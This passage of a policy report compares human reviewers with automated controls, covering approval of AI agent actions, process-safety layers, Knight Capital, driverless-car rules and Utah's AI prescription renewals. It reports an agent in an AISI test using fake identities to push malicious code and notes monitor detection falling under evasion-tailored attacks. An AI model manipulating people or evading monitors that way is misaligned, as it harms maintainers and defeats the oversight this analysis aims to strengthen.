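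The setting was again artificial, since the clinicians had only one condition to look for and were not responsible for a patient. Catch rates can also be much lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

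### How much the approval screen matters

A clerk's catch rate also depends on what her employer shows her. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed in office work such as email and procurement. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposals would have broken a restriction that the agent's user had set. The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, and each group used a different screen.

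| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

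Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last screen added no new facts but connected the existing ones, for instance by stating that the file the agent was trying to send came from raw invoice rows. It is uncertain whether connecting the facts this way reduces unsafe approvals. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points in favor of the last one, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Connecting the facts made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, of which each group approved 7 of 30.

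The volunteers came from social media, and half of what they saw was malicious. A professional who sees one bad request in a thousand may be less alert. Even so, the study suggests that the invoice company should not treat its clerk's performance as fixed. She spent 14 seconds per payment, less than volunteers typically spent on the most basic screen. Before the company compares her with an automated control, it could test what she catches with a better screen and twice the time.

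Together with the test of Claude Code's permission requests, these experiments give a wide range of catch rates:

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command during coding work | 14% |
| 27 radiologists | Wrong advice on mammograms | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| 80 volunteers | Unsafe actions by an AI agent | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
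| 48 physicians and students | Wrong advice on heart sounds, last block | 58% |
| 40 clinicians | Wrong advice on knee scans | 67% |

The rows are not comparable enough to rank the professions. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a catch rate of 50%, while mammograms are rated on several grades. The testers were also busy with other work, while the clinicians only had to judge, which may explain much of the difference in their results. An office where approvals interrupt other work is probably more like the first row than the last.

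### Tests of the control alone

Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor, the control that records where each file came from, without reviewers. They prepared 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction, and the monitor detected 107 of the violations (89.2%). It missed seven and returned "unknown", its verdict for incomplete records, on the other six. It detected 95.0% of the violations visible in a single action and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps.

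The researchers then let the monitor block actions by two agents, each running on a small language model and facing 120 malicious scenarios. This reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. It also caused each agent to complete four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

This 5.0% is not directly comparable with the 24.2% of unsafe actions that volunteers approved with the best screen, because it is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent proposed nothing unsafe. The first agent proposed an unsafe action in only 58 of its 120 runs, and six of those 58 actions got past the control, which is about 10%. (The figure of 43.3% appears in both tests by coincidence.) The cases also differed, since the volunteers judged a fixed set of scenarios while the control dealt with whatever the agents did.

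The control also had advantages that a company might not be able to give it. The restriction was already in a form that software could check, and the record of earlier steps was complete. When the researchers removed part of the record, detection of the multi-step violations fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. Attacks adapted to evade the monitor reduced detection to 75.0%. The volunteers with the best screen also had help, because it showed them the kind of evidence that the monitor collects, and the study assumed that this evidence was correct. A direct comparison would give the same cases and records to people, to the control, and to both together.

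Anthropic came closer to a direct comparison with Claude Code, because its testers and its automatic check judged the same dangerous commands. The testers missed 86.4% of them and the check missed 11%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's own figures for an earlier version of the check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real use and missed 17% of the actions in which the agent had gone too far.

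People sometimes do far better than these averages. In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing used fake identities to press an open-source project to accept malicious code, but a human maintainer caught it and refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### A worked comparison

One overall score can hide the important difference. On an invented day at the invoice company, ten of 2,000 proposed payments are wrong. Seven break a written rule, such as the one against paying an invoice twice. The other three comply with every rule but are wrong because of context, like the discount for damaged paper that nobody entered in the ledger.

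The clerk catches 60% of each kind, so on an average day she misses 2.8 payments that break a rule and 1.2 that need context, or 4 in total. The control catches 90% of the payments that break a rule and none that need context, so it misses 0.7 of the first kind and 3 of the second, or 3.7 in total. The control is slightly better by this count, but the company now misses 3 payments a day that need context, up from 1.2.

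In general, let r be the share of wrong payments that break a written rule, c the control's catch rate for those, and h the clerk's catch rate for all wrong payments. The control stops more of them than the clerk if:

r × c > h

In this example, the control catches 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the wrong payments, and the clerk catches 0.60. If only six of the ten wrong payments broke a rule, the control would catch 0.54, less than the clerk. A clerk who catches more than 70% will catch more than any control that checks only these rules, however well it is programmed, because three of the ten wrong payments don't break them. If the reviewer were as inattentive as the Claude Code testers, the control would catch more even if only about one wrong payment in six broke a rule.

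The count also treats all wrong payments as equally bad. Suppose a duplicate payment costs $500 to sort out, because honest suppliers return the money, while one that needed context to catch costs $10,000. The clerk's misses then cost 2.8 × $500 + 1.2 × $10,000 = $13,400 a day. The control's misses cost 0.7 × $500 + 3 × $10,000 = $30,350 a day, more than twice as much, although there are fewer of them.

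A gap in an automated control is also more predictable than a clerk's lapse. A fraudster can't know whether a clerk will notice a false invoice, but once he finds a type of false invoice that the control always allows, he can keep sending it.

The company could keep both the control and the clerk's review. If the clerk reviews every payment the control allows, and her chance of missing a payment doesn't depend on whether the control missed it, the two miss rates multiply, so 7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.28 rule-breaking payments get through. The control catches none of the others, so 1.2 of those get through as before, for a total of 1.48.

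It is a strong assumption that the clerk and the control make mistakes independently. If a supplier's new invoice numbering causes the software to make a mistake, it may cause the clerk to make one too. In the worst case, she misses every rule-breaking payment that the control misses. Claude Code's figures show a milder overlap: testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. The testers had not seen the check's verdicts, so the most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands were hard for both to recognize.

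The clerk may also check less carefully because she knows the control is there. If her catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, she and the control together would miss 2.59 payments a day. That is still better than either alone, but half the benefit of keeping her would be lost.

| Arrangement | Rule-breaking payments missed (of 7) | Payments needing context missed (of 3) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
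| Clerk alone | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Control alone | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.28 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Both, if the clerk misses every rule-breaking payment the control misses | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Both, if the clerk relaxes and catches only 30% | 0.49 | 2.1 | 2.59 |

Having a person recheck all 2,000 payments is expensive, and the company might do as well by having her check only selected ones. If a simple warning sign, such as a first order from a new supplier, sent two of the three context cases to a manager, and she had enough time to catch 90% of them, the company would miss 0.7 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.9 payments, the same number as in the fourth row of the table.

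These totals leave out correct payments stopped by mistake, and a control that refused every payment would have a perfect catch rate. Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 7 of 120 harmless cases as violations or unknowns. At that rate, the invoice company would hold up about 116 of its 1,990 correct payments a day to stop six wrong ones. At the 0.4% reported for Claude Code's check, it would hold up eight. Experiments in which half of the cases are bad understate this problem.

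### What process safety engineers count as a layer

Engineers in chemical plants have a method for combining people and automatic devices in one estimate. In layers of protection analysis, known as LOPA, they start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × P₁ × P₂ × ...

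If a tank would overfill once a year without safeguards, and an operator and an automatic valve each fail one time in ten, the estimated rate with both in place is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows a year, or one every hundred years. A safeguard that can be counted in this calculation is called an independent protection layer. According to *LOPA and Human Reliability*, it must be independent of the initial fault and of the other layers, capable of doing the job, kept in working order, and proven to fail no more often than the engineers claim.

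A person can be a protection layer. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Some companies don't count people as protection layers at all, partly because human error rates are so hard to measure. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, consider this a mistake. They point out that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down the plant unnecessarily.

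Bridges and colleagues accept the one-in-ten figure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act; has written criteria and instructions for when and how to respond; can respond without depending on several people; and gets feedback that shows whether the response worked. If any condition fails, the plant has to support its figure with a more detailed estimate or its own data. It also has to train everyone who might be on duty, including those who cover for sickness and holidays, and the training and records have to be audited, typically after one year and then every five years.

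The invoice company's clerk would not qualify, because she had 14 seconds and was not told afterwards whether an approval had been right. The experiments also suggest failure rates of between 24% and 86%, well above one in ten. The engineers are not necessarily too optimistic, though, because an alarm alerts an operator that something may be wrong, while the clerk had to discover that for herself.

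A manager who receives an escalated payment is in a position more like the operator's. When the purchasing manager gets the machine parts case, she knows what is in doubt and has a specific question to answer by Thursday afternoon. If she also has clear instructions and regular practice, the one-in-ten figure might plausibly apply to her.

Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. HSE (2016) says in a presentation that it refuses to credit an operator as a layer separate from the plant's ordinary control system if he relies on that system's sensor and alarm. It also refuses credit if he has other demands on his time. Bridges and colleagues exclude an operator whose own mistake started the problem, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or bad instructions, may still affect her when she has to fix the problem.

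By these standards, the invoice company may have fewer layers than it thinks. If the control and the clerk both look up account numbers in the supplier register, a fraudster who has altered the register gets past both, and only the phone call to the supplier is a separate layer. Hossain and colleagues' design has a similar weakness. The control and the reviewer's screen use the same records, which is efficient, but an error in those records can affect both the control's result and the reviewer's judgment.

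A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding is not fully independent of the AI's errors either. In the knee study, clinicians working alone misjudged 23% of the scans that the AI got wrong. After seeing the AI's answer, they misjudged 33%. An engineer who used the 23% figure would therefore underestimate how often errors get past both the AI and the reviewer.

Layers of protection that share no parts can still fail together if the same people neglect them. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a tank overfilled in 2005 and the fuel exploded. A chart of the causes by JRC, the European Commission's research centre, shows that the float in the tank's gauge kept sticking, which effectively disabled the alarms that relied on the gauge. Staff had started timing the filling with alarm clocks. A separate high-level switch was in the wrong position, and the firm that installed and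 maintained it had not understood that its design was unsuitable as an independent safeguard. The site's legal operator had no operations staff of its own, and another company did the work. The depot nominally had two layers of protection, but nobody responsible for them seems to have understood both.

### How much a clean record proves

Engineers also want evidence that a layer works, and a run of cases without an error is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the invoice company tries out its new arrangement on 250 payments and finds no serious error. To see what this proves, let p be the true rate of serious errors. If the payments are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in n payments is:

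(1 − p)ⁿ

The company can ask how high p could be before such a clean result became unlikely, say with a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 payments, the upper limit on p is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, though the true rate may be much lower. At 2,000 payments a day, a 1.2% rate would mean 24 serious errors every day. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 payments without a serious error. A single serious error among the 250 would raise the upper limit to about 1.9%.

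By the same rule, a plant needs about 30 drills in a row without a failure to support a claim that its operators fail no more than one time in ten. In one example, Bridges and colleagues recommend that each operator practise a response once a year. At that rate, a plant with ten operators would need three years of drills without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that their 240 test cases, which they made by varying 24 pairs of templates, do not count as 240 independent cases. A fixed rule gives the same result whenever it gets the same facts, so 250 similar invoices from one supplier may amount to little more than one test. A clean record is also no evidence that the control would catch a fraud that somebody invents the following month.

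The trial also has to contain enough wrong payments. If 10 payments in 2,000 are wrong, a batch of 250 will contain about one. A control that allowed every payment would make at most one or two mistakes in that batch, so the company would learn almost nothing about its catch rate. Planting errors of known kinds would work better. If the control stops all 30 planted duplicates, the company can be fairly confident that it catches at least 90% of duplicates like those. The company should also plant 30 errors that can't be spotted without context, even if it expects the control to miss them all, because the finance director should see that result before she agrees to own the control.

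The clerk should review the same 60 payments, mixed into her normal work at its normal speed. A test of this size could not distinguish her 60% from the control's 63%, but it would show which kinds of error each misses. The company has to run the test before she leaves the job, because nobody can measure afterwards what she used to catch.

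## How securities trading and driverless vehicles reassigned supervision

Regulators of securities trading and driverless vehicles have specified who takes over when a human supervisor leaves. US stockbrokers must place automatic limits on the orders that computers send to an exchange, and their chief executives must certify those controls every year. California gives driverless car companies permits that it can restrict or withdraw, and Britain is preparing a similar system. A serious failure in each sector helps show what such rules need to cover.

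### Automatic limits on stock market orders

Trading software can send orders far faster than a person could approve them. These orders may come from a broker's own strategies or from customers directing their own trades under the broker's identification. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which makes any broker with direct access to an exchange responsible for checking all the orders sent through that access.

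The rule automates the last check before an order reaches the market. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer or broker may not trade

Software can apply all of these tests using the broker's records. None of them checks whether a trade is wise, so a customer can still lose money on a foolish purchase within her limit.

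The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. This matters because a customer has an interest in loose limits, and a software vendor may lose little if the limits fail. A broker may use another company's software if it investigates the product properly and keeps exclusive control of it, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. The broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer only if that customer is also a broker, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account.

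*Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms that are still responsible for their controls but use vendors' tools without understanding them or let a trading venue set their limits. FINRA also expects firms to record why they changed a limit and to make sure temporary changes are later reversed.

People still set the limits and watch reports of completed trades. The broker must review at least once a year whether its controls work, and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The law therefore makes the chief executive accountable for the controls.

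The main duties seem to have changed little since 2010. The SEC postponed some of them from July to November 2011. In March 2026, DFIN (2026), which sells compliance software, still described exclusive control and the chief executive's certification as requirements.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

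Knight used a program called SMARS to split each incoming order into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still work.

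In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. The prices of 37 of those stocks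 moved by more than 10%, which also affected other investors.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an account for trades the system could not match to customers' orders, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not their limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

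Knight had automatic checks, but most acted before orders reached SMARS, where the error arose. No check compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop an order.

Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. A control that enforced the $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped them within a minute, long before anybody could have found the fault.

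This supports automatic limits to stop orders, but it does not show that Knight needed fewer people. Knight also needed people to check changes to its systems. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Someone assigned to read the 97 emails might also have prevented the loss.

The chief executive's certification had not helped. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed the controls were adequate. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Knight's first assessment had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011,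 when one trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The order was against the firm, not the chief executive or the technician. The rule made the case fairly simple to bring, because the SEC had to show only that Knight lacked required controls and reviews, not that a customer was injured or an employee was careless.

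### What a driver does in an automated car

A separate program can enforce the limits on trading software, but the software that drives a driverless car usually has to handle its own failures, at least for the first few seconds.

A driver can serve as the fallback, the person who takes control when the software cannot handle a situation. The safety driver in the Uber crash had to watch the road throughout and intervene without a prompt from the car. In a more capable car, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching and take over only when prompted. If nobody in the car can drive, the car has to stop safely by itself, perhaps with help from remote staff.

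London's first robotaxis still rely on constant supervision. Uber and Wayve, a British driving-software company, began carrying paying passengers in 15 cars on 3 September 2026. The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that they licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. This requirement applies however good the software is, so the driver's presence is not evidence that the software is unsafe.

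### How Britain divides the driver's job

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out how companies will be able to remove the driver. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot meet the test by promising that somebody will watch the road, so it has one less reason to employ a nominal supervisor.

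The Act assigns the driver's functions to different parties. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, probably its manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test.

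For journeys that need nobody in the driver's seat, the Act provides for a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems along the way. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives maintenance and handling breakdowns as examples of the operator's work. One company can therefore be responsible for how a taxi drives while another is responsible for dealing with its breakdowns.

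Other cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving. While the car drives itself, she will be immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how it drives. If she needs to take over, the car must issue a "transition demand" that she can perceive, give her enough time to prepare, and continue driving safely in the meantime. If she fails to respond, it must still deal with the situation safely. Like the escalation of a doubtful payment, this one has a deadline and a default, but the default cannot be to put the case on hold, because the car is moving.

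UK Parliament attached exceptions to the immunity. The user-in-charge will still be liable for being unfit or unqualified to drive, for unpaid tolls, and for where she leaves the car. She will lose her immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. She will also generally lose it when the time for taking over runs out, but will keep it for an offence that results from the car not dealing safely with her failure to respond, as required. A person who takes over in the middle of an emergency is not liable for a result of what the car did earlier unless her own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver.

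These provisions do much to prevent a moral crumple zone. But their effectiveness depends on the length of the transition period, and people who have not been watching the road may need longer than the car can safely give them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety standard, leaves the handover to other rules that the government has yet to settle.

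The Act also makes it a crime to give the government false information relevant to safety, or to withhold information that a company must provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident that then kills or seriously injures somebody. Rules under the Act may require a company to nominate a person, with her consent, to be responsible for its information. If the company commits the basic offence, she commits it too, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This is stricter than a yearly certificate because she has to show what she did to make the information accurate.

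Nobody has the immunity yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would present the statement in 2027. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

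A separate permit scheme for passenger services has been open since 15 May 2026 and allows trials without a safety driver. The government grants these permits, but a taxi-like service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the local transport authority. By September no operator had completed the first stage of approval in London. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should have the power to grant the permits itself, partly because local streets and emergency services bear the consequences.

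### The Cruise collision

California has more experience with driverless cars. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to expand its paid service to 24 hours a day. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. Formally, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. Instead, it agreed with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

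On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

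The car braked for the collision, which is the function people are most likely to test. But a human driver who had just hit somebody would normally get out and look before moving the car. Stopping safely therefore includes not moving again until it is safe.

Remote assistance is a different function. Someone in a control room might have seen the pedestrian through the car's cameras and told the car not to move, but even excellent remote staff could have helped only if the car waited for their answer.

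**Informing the regulator** is also separate, because it depends on people at the company and happens after the car has done its work. The DMV was not shown the rest of the video, and better brakes would not have changed that. A company can be honest about a terrible crash or misleading about a minor one, so how well its cars drive is a poor guide to how honest its reports are. If a regulator relies on those reports to decide whether cars may stay on the road, a misleading one also weakens its oversight of the rest of the fleet.

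### California's current rules

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 law prompted by complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes how companies must remove the driver in stages. A company must test an ordinary-sized car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe.

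The rules distinguish a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving from elsewhere, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal but does not drive it. Both need a driving licence and training and must be able to immobilise the car. The California State Assembly notes that a foreign licence is enough, so the staff can work outside the United States. The law limits working hours for taxi drivers and remote drivers of heavy lorries, but not for remote drivers of smaller vehicles.

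A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had shown how a shortage of such staff could affect a whole city. Traffic lights went out, and cars belonging to Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the state, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the chief executive personally. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. A quick answer does not guarantee that the car will move quickly, but companies must now also report how long each immobilised car stood in traffic.

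A driverless car has no driver for police to ticket. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The officer may leave it with the registration papers in the car or give it to the manufacturer's representative at the scene. Since 1 July 2026, the manufacturer has had 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car had put people in danger.

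This puts responsibility on the organisation that can change how every car in the fleet drives, rather than on a passenger or a remote assistant. But the procedure relies on the manufacturer to forward notices of its own alleged violations to the DMV. The State Assembly points out that police need not send the DMV a copy and that the violation itself carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would be fined and could eventually lose her licence. A manufacturer that fails to forward a notice does risk losing its permit.

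The DMV can now also respond to problems by limiting a company's fleet size, area, hours or weather conditions, or by requiring a person in the car. These options make it easier to act before a disaster, because a regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate too long, as the DMV arguably did with Cruise in August 2023.

### What the two sectors have in common

Both sectors combine automatic control with an owner whom a regulator can identify before anything goes wrong.

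| | US securities trading | Driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Function automated | Checking each order against fixed limits | Driving, and stopping safely after a failure |
| Who must own the control | The broker with market access | The authorised self-driving entity in Britain; the manufacturer in California |
| What remains with people | Setting limits, checking changes, disconnecting faulty systems and certifying the controls | Helping stranded cars, answering emergency services and reporting incidents; in some British cars, taking over on demand |
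| What the failure showed | Knight's limit was useless because it could not stop an order | Cruise's car could brake, but it moved again while the pedestrian was in danger |

However, trading firms and driverless-car companies have different incentives. Knight lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to want a working limit. Much of the harm from an unsafe driverless car falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say in how carefully the company tests it. Vehicle regulators therefore cannot rely on the company's fear of losing money, and have to do more before the service starts.

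### Whether hiring, lending and welfare could copy the model

An employer that removes a recruiter could similarly install a control, name an owner and ask a regulator for a licence. These steps would protect applicants only under certain conditions, which are easier to meet in trading and transport than in hiring.

Measurable limits are easiest to set in trading, where a broker can state its maximum exposure in dollars. They are harder to set for driverless vehicles. Britain's draft standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, but the Department for Transport found no clear definition of one, so it proposes to test behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Crashes can still be counted, and the department cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. The London Assembly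 doubts that such results will carry over to London's streets.

An employer has no equivalent count because it seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A lender can measure its losses on the loans it makes, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Welfare decisions are easier to check in one respect, because the law usually determines what somebody should receive. But the correct amount may depend on evidence the agency lacks. Under Robodebt, for example, recipients had to look for old payslips.

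Many lenders already have a licensing body, but a licence to lend is not approval of a particular scoring system. Employers generally don't need a licence to hire, and licensing all of them would be a vast undertaking. A regulator could instead license the providers of hiring software, but an employer can misuse a good product by choosing a bad cut-off score. A welfare agency is part of the government that would be supervising it, so its regulator would need enough independence to stop a scheme that ministers were relying on for savings.

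**Reliable incident data** may be the hardest condition to meet. A car crash leaves damage and often witnesses. Autonomous vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to the federal safety regulator in a year, according to the State Assembly. Even so, the DMV used to learn about cars stuck in traffic from social media and news reports. A rejected job applicant usually does not know whether an error caused her rejection, and the employer has little reason to investigate. Welfare appeals reveal some mistakes, but only for people who appeal.

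The case for copying the model is strongest in welfare. If a named official had been required to certify every year that Robodebt's debts were lawful, the early legal warnings would have been harder to leave out. An offence like the one in Britain's vehicle law would also have given officials a personal reason not to mislead the Ombudsman. A regulator with California's range of powers could have limited the number of debt letters while it investigated, without first proving that the entire scheme was unlawful.

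Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in good faith, but it did not prevent the firm's sudden loss. A similar certificate for a hiring system could be even less useful, because no sudden loss would expose the mistake. A licence might also lead people to think a rejection must be correct, even though the licensing body never considered their cases. Someone who loses a job or a benefit has a claim to an explanation and a fair hearing, and an owner who answers only to a regulator provides neither.

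Copying parts of the model would probably be better than waiting until all three conditions are met. A welfare agency could start with a binding limit of, say, 500 debt notices a week. An independent body would check a random sample of 300 proposed debts against payslips before allowing the agency to send more. By the rule of three, finding no wrong debts in the sample would suggest an error rate below about 1%. Robodebt would very probably have failed this check because so many recipients had irregular earnings.

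Lenders could similarly approve a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise narrowly refuse and see how many repay. In hiring, no document establishes who deserved the job, but a regulator could still send a system pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age. This would test for one kind of unfairness without relying on the employer to report it, though it would not show whether the system picks good employees.

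## Utah's staged withdrawal of physicians from prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by the company Doctronic. State law normally reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah has set that law aside for Doctronic to test whether software can make these decisions safely. Physicians are supposed to withdraw in stages. Doctronic develops the system and runs the service, so it is both the provider and the deployer.

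The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Accounts from November 2026 describe the service as still running, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. The office can end it at any time and for any reason.

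The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The agreement lists 192 medicines in nine groups, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* now gives the number as 190. Controlled substances and injectables are excluded. Short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring are also excluded, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

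### When the physicians are supposed to leave

In Phase One, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

The physician therefore stops being a reviewer, in the sense used here, when Phase One ends. In Phase Two, she may find a mistake after the patient has started taking the tablets.

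The length of Phase One is less clear. The signed agreement sets it at the first 250 patients and Phase Two at the next 1,000, without mentioning drug groups. But Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Doctronic requires physicians to review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Deseret News (2026) described a similar condition in April. With nine groups, physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. The office's director can amend the safety plan in writing, so the stricter version may bind the company. But it may instead be the company's own policy, which it could drop.

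No group appears to have left Phase One. In April, Doctronic had not yet reached 250 renewals in all nine groups. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians were still reviewing every refill order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. By the end of September, the system had completed fewer than 600 renewals, so at most two groups could have reached 250 if only completed renewals count.

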